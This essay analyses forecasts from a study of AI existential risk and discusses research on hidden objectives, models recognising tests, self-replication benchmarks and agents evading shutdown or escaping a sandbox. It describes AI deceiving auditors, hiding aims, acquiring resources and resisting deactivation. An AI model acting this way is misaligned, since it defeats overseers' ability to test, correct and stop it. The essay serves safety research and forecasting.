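Blake, also a skeptic, thought a vast AI-driven project that threatened to make the Earth uninhabitable would hardly go unnoticed. Blake worried more about deadly viruses, poisons or tiny robots, which someone or something might build fairly easily without raising an alarm. On this account, people could miss the motive entirely and still notice the preparations, but only if the preparations were large.

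### How long the period of warning would last

Trial and error also needs time. If an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, developers may get no chance to learn from the weaker version. Three participants argued about this on the study's forum.

Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that many technologies help improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also thought that AI companies had no shortage of talented people to hire. They employed a few hundred very clever people in a world with millions, and could in principle have expanded their research a thousandfold, but judged that it would cost too much. An AI researcher that was as good as a human and just as expensive might therefore not speed up research at all.

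Xander, in the concerned group, replied that the number of people inventing things has been the main limit on economic growth, and that a company could add digital researchers much faster than humans can raise and educate children. Xander also disputed the point about brains, because even a rich company needs years to find and train good researchers. AI labour also looked cheap. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, cost customers about six cents per 600 or 700 words, and Xander had used it to write long programs for a dollar or two.

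Kim answered that Google could afford to hire many more AI researchers but chose not to, so it evidently didn't expect high enough returns. Dean argued that data centres take years to build and that manufacturers probably could not make even five times as many of the necessary chips. A human-level AI would not immediately have the exotic technology it would need to get around these limits.

Xander's prices are relevant to Kim's argument, since Kim had accepted that things would be different if AI researchers became much cheaper than human ones. They don't refute Dean's argument, because cheap AI researchers would still need chips to run on. But even Dean was arguing for years instead of months. A few years might be enough for several rounds of testing and correction, though that is much shorter than the long, gradual period the skeptics' first premise suggests.

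One of the study's forecasts lets us check how much the skeptics relied on that premise. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading AI benchmark would fall 100-fold within a month. Both groups tended to treat such a drop as a sign that AI could improve itself. The median concerned participant gave it a 15% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2%.

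If efficiency jumped a hundredfold, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe would be 32%, compared with about 23% if it didn't. The skeptics' median would be 0.3% instead of 0.1%. So the skeptics would think the jump raised the risk but would still consider catastrophe very unlikely. Their confidence can't rest mainly on the belief that progress will be smooth, unless they doubted that even a jump this large would lead quickly to much more dangerous systems. These were ten-minute forecasts, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the gap between 0.3% and 32% is too large to be explained by haste.

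### Forecasts of deception and of instrumental convergence

Two other ten-minute questions were about the evidence. The first was whether a large, state-of-the-art model would provide a significant concrete example of power-seeking by 2030. To count, the model had to show that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. The median concerned participant gave this a 15% chance and the median skeptic 5%.

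| By 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained deception of experts | Concerned | 15% | 18% | 21.33% |
| Sustained deception of experts | Skeptics | 5% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Four demonstrations of instrumental convergence | Concerned | 65% | 21% | 21% |
| Four demonstrations of instrumental convergence | Skeptics | 14% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

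Neither group thought a demonstration of deception was likely. This is slightly surprising for the concerned group, some of whom expected AI systems with dangerous aims within decades. But the answer can only be "yes" if someone discovers the deception, so a "no" in 2030 could mean that no model was able to deceive experts for long, or that one did and the experts never found out.

That may also be why the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe is lower after a "yes" than after a "no", since a deception that people have documented has been caught. This is a guess, because participants gave little or no written reasoning for such quick forecasts. The difference is also small. Zoe, whose answers were typical of the group on this question, would go from 21% to 18%. Blake, the typical skeptic, would go from 0.20% to 0.22%.

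The other question was whether researchers would publish, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains independently showing instrumental convergence. This is the hypothesized tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It would give an AI a motive for a treacherous turn, because an AI with almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off.

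The concerned group's median probability that this evidence would appear was 65%, and the skeptics' was 14%. This was the second-largest percentage-point gap between the two groups' medians in the study. Yet the median value of information was zero in both groups, meaning that most participants did not think the evidence would matter.

The short comments that Rosenberg and colleagues collected help explain this. Ume, in the concerned group, thought that such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate, so a few more examples would add little new information. Gus, a skeptic, had already read one paper that claimed to show it and expected more such papers. Gus thought this only meant that people would not trust AI to act independently. Wesley complained that the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted as a demonstration, and called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless".

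The skeptics' medians differ slightly, at 0.15% and 0.10%. This is compatible with a median value of information of zero, because a group's median can move when only one or two people near the middle change their forecasts.

The result shows that a published laboratory demonstration would not have satisfied skeptics, even though they often objected that instrumental convergence was only a theory. In a discussion of a similar question, Blake was already convinced that the risk was plausible and wanted to know whether it was likely. Four demonstrations that something can happen do little to establish how likely it is.

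### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers have since begun to test directly whether people can find a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run largely by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective that its users would not want, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

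The objective was to exploit errors in the kind of rating model that developers use in training. The researchers gave the language model invented documents about these errors, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and it learned to add chocolate where it made no sense. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it questions and read the answers. The result favors the skeptics because it shows that people can sometimes find a hidden objective even when the model doesn't reveal it. It also suggests that success depends heavily on how much access people have to the model and its training data.

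The exercise was easier than the real problem in some respects. The teams had good reason to think there was something to find. The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting, which investigators could find by searching. If an objective arose by accident, there might be no such documents. There is also no sign that this model was planning how to evade its investigators, as Bostrom's would.

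In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an AI agent. Working alone, it succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. The single-attempt rate is low, but a developer can run an automated audit hundreds of times, which a team of experts can't do. The remaining failures suggest that repeating the audit helps less when every attempt misses the same thing.

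### Whether models can tell that someone is testing them

The treacherous turn also requires a system to know when it is safe to misbehave. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use.

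The score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. That result is from early 2025, and models have become much more capable since then, so current ones may well score higher.

Models' ability to recognise tests removes one reason for confidence in the results, but it doesn't show that they use the ability to mislead anyone, since an honest model could recognise a test too. Researchers have separately found that current models sometimes act to avoid oversight in controlled experiments, so the possibility that they would mislead testers is no longer purely theoretical.

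A score of 0.83 also means that a system would sometimes mistake a test for real use. A misaligned system that made this mistake would sometimes misbehave in front of its testers, and enough tests would probably expose it. To avoid being caught, it would have to behave well whenever it had the slightest suspicion of a test, which would be nearly all the time. That good behavior would protect people while it lasted. The danger would come from situations that no tester could convincingly imitate, such as having control of something important.

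### What a caught case says about the others

Suppose a developer is about to release its most capable model. In internal tests, the model sometimes does things it is not authorised to do, and the developer cancels the release.

This would be close to what the skeptics predicted, since the fault showed up in testing and the developer noticed it before the model's public release. Such a case should somewhat reassure anyone who thinks advanced AI will give no sign of misalignment until it is too late.

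A model exceeding its authority in a test would be much weaker evidence against the treacherous turn. We would expect this from a system that either was not trying to hide the fault or was not good at hiding it, whereas Bostrom's argument is about systems that are both willing and able to hide it. The case would also suggest that developers can't reliably prevent such behaviour even in their best models. It would therefore be a reason to raise both *m*, the chance that misalignment arises, and *s*, the chance that a sign appears in time, in the earlier formula. Whether the total risk should go up or down depends on which of them moves more.

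Even if developers catch a fault before release, the model may already have had the chance to do harm. Developers run their models internally while testing them, and if the barriers fail, a model can act on other people's computers during that time.

The larger difficulty is that we only count the cases that somebody catches. Ten caught cases could mean that ten models were misaligned and people found them all, or that a hundred were and people missed ninety. Biologists have a similar problem estimating how many fish are in a lake, so they catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks.

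Auditors could do much the same. Suppose two teams work separately and each finds ten faults in a model, with eight in common. The overlap suggests each team finds about 80% of the faults, so the model probably has 12 or 13, of which the teams have found 12 between them. But this assumes that the faults one team misses are no harder than the rest for the other team to find. A model that hides a fault on purpose will hide it from both teams, and their close agreement will make them more confident than they should be.

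Planted objectives avoid this problem because the researchers know how many were planted. If auditors keep finding them at the same rate as models become more capable and more practiced at concealment, that would support the skeptics' second premise, while a falling rate would support Bostrom. Four teams and one model are too few to show a trend.

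## The question about dangerous-capability tests that narrowed the gap most

Hidden aims are hard to find, so testers often check whether an AI system could do serious harm if it had a bad aim, which is easier to observe. Participants in the 2023 study forecast the result of one such test. This question was the study's best convergent crux, meaning the one whose answer was expected to narrow the disagreement most. But the forecasts imply only a small narrowing, which depends mostly on testers finding nothing.

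### What the testers would have to conclude

The question named ARC Evals, an organisation that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe and that now calls itself METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). It asked whether ARC Evals, "or a project with similar objectives", would conclude by December 31, 2030 that "state-of-the-art AI models have the ability to" do three things:

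1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication". The model has to produce a detailed, workable plan for copying itself without a person's direct help. It doesn't have to make the copy.
2. "effectively acquire resources". The model has to obtain what it needs to run and to copy itself, such as money or computers.
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". Outside a controlled environment, the model has to resist attempts to shut it down.

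Testers could demonstrate the abilities in the real world or in a close simulation, and would judge effectiveness by their own standards. If several projects disagreed, a panel of experts would try to determine the majority view.

The third condition leaves the most room for interpretation. A model might meet it by renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever someone shut one down. Or it might have to break into well-defended private data centres and keep running there, which would take a team of skilled human engineers. A forecaster assuming the first version could reasonably give a much higher probability than one assuming the second.

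Some skeptics doubted that a "yes" would mean much. Ash thought models might meet the conditions "in an underwhelming way" and could not tell how the judges would decide. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed.

### What each group expected

Participants answered the question twice, first in about ten minutes and later, with slightly different wording, in about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians:

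| Version | Group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Concerned | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Ten minutes | Skeptics | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| One hour | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |
| One hour | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

The groups' forecasts of a "yes" overlapped in the one-hour version. The concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 3% to 60% and the skeptics' from 0.0001% to 25%, but eight of the 11 skeptics gave 4% or less.

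After a "yes", five members of the concerned group would raise their forecasts by between 5 and 20 percentage points, while two would lower theirs, by 8 and 57 points. The increases don't show up when the one-hour medians are compared with the group's starting median of 25%. If we use the median change instead of the median forecast, a "yes" moves a concerned participant from 22.9% to 30.5%. The skeptics' median forecast after a "yes" is 1%, ten times their starting median, but their median change is smaller, from 0.1% to 0.25%.

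Two skeptics would change their minds a great deal. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, because a strong "yes" would suggest that developers were building systems that were hard to control and increasingly able to act on their own. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%. Kim was afraid of an AI that spreads like a computer virus, which a single mistake or one resentful person might release even if most AI systems were aligned. (Kim described this as roughly a 100-fold increase in risk, but the two forecasts differ by a factor of 250, so neither number can be very exact.)

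But Gus gave only a 3.5% chance of a "yes", and Kim only 0.1%, so the skeptics' willingness to respond to evidence adds little to the expected narrowing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that if the skeptics accepted the concerned group's probabilities of a "yes", their median value of information (how much they would expect to learn from the answer) would be about 120 times as high.

James, another skeptic, explained why a "yes" would not necessarily lead to disaster. A model might only barely have the three abilities, and the question did not require it to have used them outside a test, to be able to improve itself, or to harm anyone. A "yes" would also probably lead people to work harder on alignment and safeguards. These are good reasons for a skeptic to stay well below 25% after a "yes", but weaker reasons for not raising their forecast at all, since a model with the three abilities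 would be harder to stop if something else went wrong.

### How often it was the best question

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the question that would most reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 pairs. The evaluation question came first for 49 pairs, 33 with the one-hour version and 16 with the ten-minute version. The next most common top question, which came first for seven pairs, was whether an AI would, without being asked, write and release software better than itself at writing AI software.

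This comparison slightly favors the evaluation question, which had two versions and so two chances to come first. A question about AI causing two increasingly severe disasters also had two versions, which together came first for 11 pairs. But the one-hour version of the evaluation question would be well ahead even on its own.

The evaluation question came first, but it may do little to settle the argument. For many pairs, its answer would not change the expected disagreement, and a few pairs would expect to disagree more.

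### The median pair

When the researchers ranked the pairs by the percentage of their disagreement that the one-hour question would remove, the pair in the middle was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. Blake gave a 15% chance of a "yes" and Yael gave 31.5%. Their forecasts of catastrophe were as follows:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
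| After a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake's 15% corresponds to odds of about 0.176 to 1, and Yael's 31.5% to odds of about 0.460 to 1. The geometric mean of these, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.285 to 1, which gives a compromise probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then

0.2217 × 30.28 + 0.7783 × 19.20 ≈ 21.7 percentage points.

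The gap therefore narrows by about one point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly smaller expected gap of 21.48 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it falls by 5.35%, and apply that percentage to the original 22.7 points.

If we use Yael's own 31.5% instead of the compromise 22.17%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so Yael doesn't expect to end up any closer to Blake. She can't consistently expect her own forecast to fall on average, and Blake's hardly moves either way. Nearly all of the narrowing therefore comes from using the lower probability, which gives more weight to the outcome that would make Yael less worried. Blake, who thinks a "yes" is less likely, expects the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points.

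As a result, the expected narrowing grows as the skeptic becomes more confident that testers will find nothing. If Blake had put the chance of a "yes" at 1%, as the median skeptic did, and kept the same forecasts of catastrophe, the compromise probability would have been about 6%. The gap would have narrowed by 2.8 points instead of one, though neither person would have changed their mind about how dangerous the abilities are.

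A "yes" would leave Blake and Yael further apart than they started. They would come closer together only after a "no", and almost all of the change would be in Yael's view. Rosenberg and colleagues' explanation is that years of further progress without these abilities appearing would reassure the concerned group.

Other pairs could react differently. If Gus were paired with a concerned participant who would go from 25% to 17% after a "yes", that answer would cut their gap from 24.5 points to 12, because each would move towards the other. A "no" would widen it to about 30 points. But their compromise probability for a "yes" is only about 13%, so the same calculation predicts that their gap will widen.

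### Why a "yes" would reassure some concerned participants

Xander's forecast would rise from 35% to 45% after a "yes", because dangerous AI would seem likely to arrive sooner. Riley expected the same effect but also thought an adequate policy response would become more likely, and did not know which would matter more. Yael thought a "yes" was probably a moderately bad sign but admitted being confused about it.

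Zoe would become slightly less worried if testers discovered these abilities by 2030, because that would mean they were doing their job well. This is a reasonable inference for someone who had worried that nobody would look for dangerous abilities or recognise them. The discovery would be less reassuring if it came only after companies had put the model to use.

Ume made the most extreme forecast, falling from 60% to 3% after a "yes". Ume doubted that people would think it wise to let a powerful model try these things in an open enough environment. If they did and the model succeeded, there were two possibilities:

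- The model is aligned. It shows what it can do because people asked, and has no further plan to exploit its abilities.
- The model is misaligned. It is capable enough to get resources and avoid shutdown in competition with people, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It is also foolish enough to reveal itself when an attempt to take over would probably fail.

Most of the 6% chance Ume gave to a "yes" came from the first possibility, because Ume thought the second covered a narrow range of abilities.

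The argument assumes that a misaligned model would think strategically about whether to reveal its abilities. A model could have unintended aims and still do what testers tell it to, without considering what they might learn. Testers could then find the abilities in a misaligned model even if it was neither foolish nor at an unusual point between weak and dangerous. Even if the first model to pass were aligned, other developers might soon build equally capable models that were not. A fall to 3% therefore seems too large.

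Ume's forecasts also imply that a "no" would be slightly bad news. Ume put the chance of a "yes" at 6% and the chance of catastrophe after a "yes" at 3%, so the chance after a "no" has to be about 64% to be consistent with the original 60%. Yael and Ume were both in the concerned group, but they would move their forecasts in opposite directions if testers found nothing.

### Whether a "no" says anything about hidden aims

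The researchers labelled the ten-minute version "Evidence of misalignment", but both versions are about a model's abilities, not its aims. Blake noticed this problem and thought the question was mostly about whether testers could pressure a model into behavior that might indicate misalignment. Blake would have given a far lower probability if the question had been about a model doing these things unprompted in the real world.

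Suppose it is 2031 and testers have found no model with all three abilities. Someone who expects AI systems to hide their aims should find this somewhat reassuring about timing. A model that can't get resources or resist being shut down has fewer ways to act on a hidden aim, and a more capable model would have fewer years left before 2100 to do so. But the result should hardly change her view of how often models have hidden aims.

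How much a "no" should reassure Yael about timing depends on how likely testers are to find the abilities if they exist. Yael gave a "yes" a 31.5% chance. If she also thought testers would miss the abilities half the time, she would have to put the chance that some model will have them by 2030 at 63%. After a "no", that chance would fall to 46%, whereas it would fall to zero if testers never missed the abilities.

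Testers might miss dangerous abilities because, as Ume suggested, nobody dared to run a realistic test on the most powerful models. A model might also fail on purpose, which would require it to recognise that it was being tested.

But abilities are probably harder to hide than aims. Customers pay for many of the skills a model would use to copy itself, such as managing servers and writing software. A model that did this work well for customers but failed whenever it was asked to copy itself would look suspicious, although testers might assume that its developer had trained it to refuse such tasks.

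A "no" could also hide a lot of progress, because the question requires all three abilities. If a model could plan its replication and get money but could not evade shutdown, the answer would still be "no".

### Test results for each condition

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks used by the British government's AI Security Institute, measures the skills a model would need to copy itself. The tasks cover four areas: getting resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) out of its developer's systems, running the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and found that they succeeded at many tasks and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

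The first condition, devising a plan for replication, looks closest to being met. The models in *RepliBench* could start new instances with cloud providers, write self-spreading programs, and copy weights protected by simple security. In some respects this goes beyond planning. But the question requires the plan to be effective, and a plan that works only when the weights are poorly guarded might fail against a careful developer.

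For the second condition, acquiring resources, the models had trouble with the identity checks that banks and other companies run on customers. Success on the other tasks in this area would not fully settle whether the models met the condition, because for safety UK AISI used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. The evaluation question allows simulations if they are close to real conditions, so someone would have to judge whether these were close enough. A simulated payment service may be easier to get past than a real one with years of experience of fraud.

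These models also had difficulty with the third condition, evading deactivation, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Two of the concerned participants who had given a "yes" a low probability in 2023 had expected this to be the main obstacle. Stella considered it much harder than the other two conditions. Zoe pointed out that cloud servers keep logs that people could use to trace the copies, so a model would need to find other computers, perhaps by hacking into them. The 2025 results fit their reasoning fairly well.

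METR, the organisation named in the question, has published more recent evidence on this condition. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Testers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and some non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the report's conclusion that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

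METR's assessment covers motive as well as ability, so it is better evidence on misalignment than a simple "yes" to the evaluation question would be. But it does not show that the third condition has been met. Agents that "plausibly" have an ability have not demonstrated it, and starting something unnoticed is easier than keeping it going once people are trying to stop it. The agents were also working inside the companies, whereas the condition is about models operating outside a controlled environment.

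The question also requires testers to show the abilities under realistic conditions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, describes several of the skills needed for self-replication as improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". The news site Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* opens by reporting fast increases in self-replication capabilities without this qualification. The increases may well be fast, but results from simplified environments are not enough for a "yes".

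Succeeding at separate tasks also doesn't show that a model can carry out the whole process of replication. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do all the *RepliBench* tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could. If replication took five steps and a model had an 80% chance of completing each, it would complete all five on the first try only about a third of the time. It might do better if it could keep trying, unless a failed attempt alerted its developer.

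None of these results settles the evaluation question. The models tested in 2025 are now well behind the best ones, so current models may succeed where those failed. With more than four years left, a 1% chance of a "yes" looks too low, and even the concerned group's 25% may be too low.

If so, the question may no longer bring the median pair closer together on average. Given Blake's and Yael's forecasts, the expected gap shrinks only if the chance of a "yes" is below about 31%, and it grows if the chance is higher.

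## Why the same warning can raise one forecast and lower another

Participants in the 2023 study also forecast what they would think if an AI system did serious damage without ending civilisation, an event often called a warning shot. When the concerned group spent an hour on a question about two growing disasters, its median forecast of existential catastrophe was lower if the disasters happened than if they didn't.

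### Forecasts about disasters

The simplest question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. Another question required two disasters. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage.

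Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the second question as being about AIs that kill large, increasing numbers of people, but its full text doesn't require any deaths. Two software failures that cost $1 billion and then $10 billion would be enough.

A third question was whether an AI would be found to have changed or heavily influenced a democratic election without anyone directing it to. These are the medians for all three:

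| By 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "yes" | Catastrophe forecast if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
| One disaster | Skeptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Two growing disasters, ten minutes | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23.33% |
| Two growing disasters, ten minutes | Skeptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two growing disasters, one hour | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23.38% |
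| Two growing disasters, one hour | Skeptics | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| AI influences an election | Concerned | 2% | 20% | 20.9% |
| AI influences an election | Skeptics | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |

The skeptics' median is higher after a "yes" in every case. After two growing disasters, it would be 1.3%, which is 13 times their starting median but still very low for a world in which AI may recently have killed 100,000 people.

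The groups also differed on whether one disaster would lead to another. Almost any pair of disasters that satisfies the second question would also satisfy the first, so we can divide the second question's ten-minute median by the first's to estimate how often a world with one large disaster would also have the growing pair. This gives about 53% for the concerned group and 7% for the skeptics, though these figures are rough because they combine medians. Perhaps the skeptics expected people to prevent another disaster, or thought there would be too little time for one before 2030.

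### Why an extra fifty minutes mattered

The concerned group's median forecast after a "yes" fell from 37% in the ten-minute version to 17% in the one-hour version. The forecast after a "no" hardly changed, which makes sense because most participants already expected a "no".

The extra time may have led people to consider how governments would react to a disaster. The wording had also changed during the study, when Rosenberg and colleagues clarified that the one-hour version covered some deliberate misuse. A terrorist who used AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon would count, but the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not, because similar violence could have happened without them. The researchers also excluded financial losses such as a fall in a company's share price.

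The range of answers is probably a larger problem. In the one-hour version, one concerned participant gave a 90% chance of catastrophe after a "yes" and another gave 6%. When 11 answers are this far apart, one person can move the median a long way. Suppose the answers were 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 37, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent, which gives a median of 17%. If the person who said 10% changes to 40%, the median rises to 37%.

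These answers are invented, so they don't show that this is what happened. But they do show why we shouldn't conclude that the concerned group as a whole found disasters alarming at first and reassuring on reflection, since its members hardly shared a view to begin with.

The instability also affects whether the question counts as a convergent or divergent crux. The ten-minute answers imply that the median pair's disagreement would shrink by about 1%, but the one-hour answers imply that it would grow by 0.9%. Both figures are too close to zero for the label to mean much.

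The skeptics' forecasts after a "yes" also changed a lot, from 0.32% to 1.3%, but they stayed on the same side of the "no" forecast. If such a disaster happens, these forecasts will be a poor guide to how either group reacts.

### How two people can agree about a warning and move apart

Some opposite reactions are perfectly reasonable. Suppose that Maria and Leo both divide the possible futures into dangerous worlds, where someone builds a powerful misaligned AI, and safe worlds, where nobody does. They agree on the following invented numbers:

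- A warning sign appears in 50% of dangerous worlds and 5% of safe ones.
- In dangerous worlds, catastrophe follows 20% of the time if there was a sign and 60% of the time if there wasn't, because people who have been warned take precautions.
- Safe worlds never end in an AI catastrophe.

Maria and Leo disagree only about how common dangerous worlds are. Maria thinks half of all worlds are dangerous, and Leo thinks 1% are.

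Out of 1,000 possible worlds, Maria expects 500 to be dangerous. A sign appears in 250 of the dangerous worlds, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. The other 250 show no sign, and 150 of them end in catastrophe. That makes 200 catastrophes, so her forecast before any sign appears is 20%. She also expects a sign in 25 of the safe worlds. If Maria sees a sign, she is in one of 275 worlds, 50 of which end in catastrophe, so her forecast falls to 18.2%.

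For Leo, we need 10,000 worlds to avoid fractions. Only 100 are dangerous. Fifty of these show a sign, and ten of those end in catastrophe. The other 50 show no sign, and 30 of them end in catastrophe. His initial forecast is therefore 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. But 495 of the safe worlds also show a sign. When Leo sees a sign, he is in one of 545 worlds, of which ten end in catastrophe, so his forecast rises to 1.8%.

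| | Maria | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is dangerous | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of a sign | 27.5% | 5.45% |
| Catastrophe forecast before the answer | 20% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe forecast after a sign | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Catastrophe forecast if no sign appears | 20.7% | 0.32% |

Both of them learn from the sign that the world is more likely to be dangerous, which is bad news, and that people have been warned, which is good news if the danger is real. Maria already thought danger quite likely, so for her the good news slightly outweighs the bad. Leo had hardly believed in the danger, and his estimate of it rises from 1% to about 9%.

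A sign should raise a forecast of catastrophe if signs are more common before catastrophes than they are in general. In both Maria's and Leo's numbers, a quarter of catastrophes come after a sign. Maria gives a sign a 27.5% chance, which is more than a quarter, so seeing one lowers her forecast. Leo gives it only 5.45%, so seeing one raises his. With the other numbers unchanged, a sign raises the forecast of anyone who thinks fewer than about 44% of worlds are dangerous, and lowers it for anyone who thinks more are.

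So two people can react to a warning in opposite ways even when they agree about whether misalignment would be noticed. Maria and Leo agree exactly on that and on how much a warning would help.

Maria's reaction depends on her belief that people would respond well. If the chance of catastrophe in a dangerous world were 60% with or without a warning, seeing one would raise her forecast from 30% to about 55%. Someone who becomes less worried after a warning must therefore expect it to help, or think that the worst dangers usually come without such a warning.

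### Applying the rule to the study

For the one-hour question about two growing disasters, the same calculation gives nearly the same result for both groups, even though their forecasts of catastrophe are far apart. The concerned group's medians imply that about 3.7% of existential catastrophes would come after such disasters by 2030, and the skeptics' medians imply about 3.2%. The concerned group gave the disasters a 5% chance, which is above 3.7%, so the disasters would lower its forecast of catastrophe. The skeptics gave them a 0.25% chance, far below 3.2%, so their forecast would rise sharply.

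The two groups nearly agree in the one-hour version about how often catastrophes come with this kind of warning, but that may be luck, because the ten-minute medians imply 14% for the concerned group and 0.6% for the skeptics.

A low share would not be surprising in itself, because the disasters have to happen by 2030, while the catastrophe can happen at any time before 2100. A participant who expects dangerous AI in the 2060s would not expect many of the relevant warnings in the 2020s.

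### When a "yes" also means that people are in control

Participants explained their opposite reactions most clearly on a question about economic growth. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2070, the world economy would produce over 15% more in a year than in any earlier year. If the answer were yes, ten of the 22 participants would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Both groups included people who would raise their forecast and people who would lower it.

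Vincent, in the concerned group, would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% after a "yes" and 13.9% after a "no". Vincent thought economically useful AI and AI that could end the world probably had a lot in common, so rapid growth would suggest that dangerous systems were near.

The forecast from Stella, also in the concerned group, would move to 1% after a "yes" and 19.8% after a "no". The question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. A "yes" would therefore mean that people had already learned to control extremely powerful systems, and a catastrophe would require a later system to escape methods that had worked until then.

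Stella's inference is sound, but 1% seems too low. A company could control one generation of AI and then lose control of the next in the thirty years between 2070 and 2100. Vincent gives little weight to the evidence of control included in the question. They disagree partly about which feature of the same future matters more.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecast like this could be about either the effect of the event itself, with everything else unchanged, or what the world would probably be like if the event had happened. They think most participants had the second in mind. Forecasters can therefore think that a world with an early disaster has better prospects than one without, even if they don't believe that killing 10,000 people makes AI safer.

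### What people imagine when they hear "disaster"

Maria and Leo respond to the same sign, but the study's participants had to imagine one. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report, with pointing out that this could make people seem to disagree when they don't. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture an AI defying powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a program that meets the definition on a technicality.

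Suppose two skeptics both start with a forecast of 0.1%. They agree that a disaster caused by terrorists using AI would leave their forecast unchanged, while one caused by an AI acting on its own would raise it to 1%. The first thinks nine out of ten AI disasters would be the terrorist kind, so her average forecast after a disaster is 0.19%. The second thinks only one in ten would be, which gives 0.91%. They seem to disagree by a factor of nearly five about how worrying a disaster would be, but they would give the same forecast once they knew which kind had happened.

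This differs from the case of Maria and Leo, who would still disagree no matter how much detail they were given. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by giving participants a full description of an invented incident. If the difference between their reactions mostly disappears, they had been picturing different events.

Blake, a skeptic, noticed another ambiguity while forecasting whether AI would kill 60% of humanity. Under the rules, AI counted as the cause if a panel judged that the event would not have happened without AI technology developed after 2022. Blake expected AI to become so widespread that it would be hard to think of a catastrophe, other than an asteroid impact, without a major AI component.

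The same test of causation applied to the one-hour disaster question. If hospitals, airlines and power companies all rely on AI, an ordinary accident may be one that could not have happened without AI, but we would learn little from it about whether AI systems have dangerous aims.

### Misaligned, or just badly contained?

An incident can start this sort of argument without killing anyone. Suppose a developer is testing whether its AI agents can break into computers. The test environment is supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents get out and break into another company's systems. The damage is far below $1 billion, so the incident wouldn't count under either disaster question.

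Some people will say that the AI was misaligned, and others that the developer failed to contain it. Both can be true. A faulty barrier explains how the agents reached the other company, but we also need to know why they attacked it. There are several possibilities:

- The agents thought the company's computers were part of the test. They were then doing what the developer had asked, and the attack is weak evidence about their aims.
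- They knew the computers were off limits but expected the attack to help them score well, perhaps by showing them how the scoring worked. This is misalignment, since the developer wanted a fair test of their ability, but it needn't involve any wish for power beyond the test.
- They wanted access or resources that they could use after the test ended. This is much closer to what the concerned group fears.

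Better barriers would have protected the other company in all three cases, but the agents in the second and third would still have had the unintended aim.

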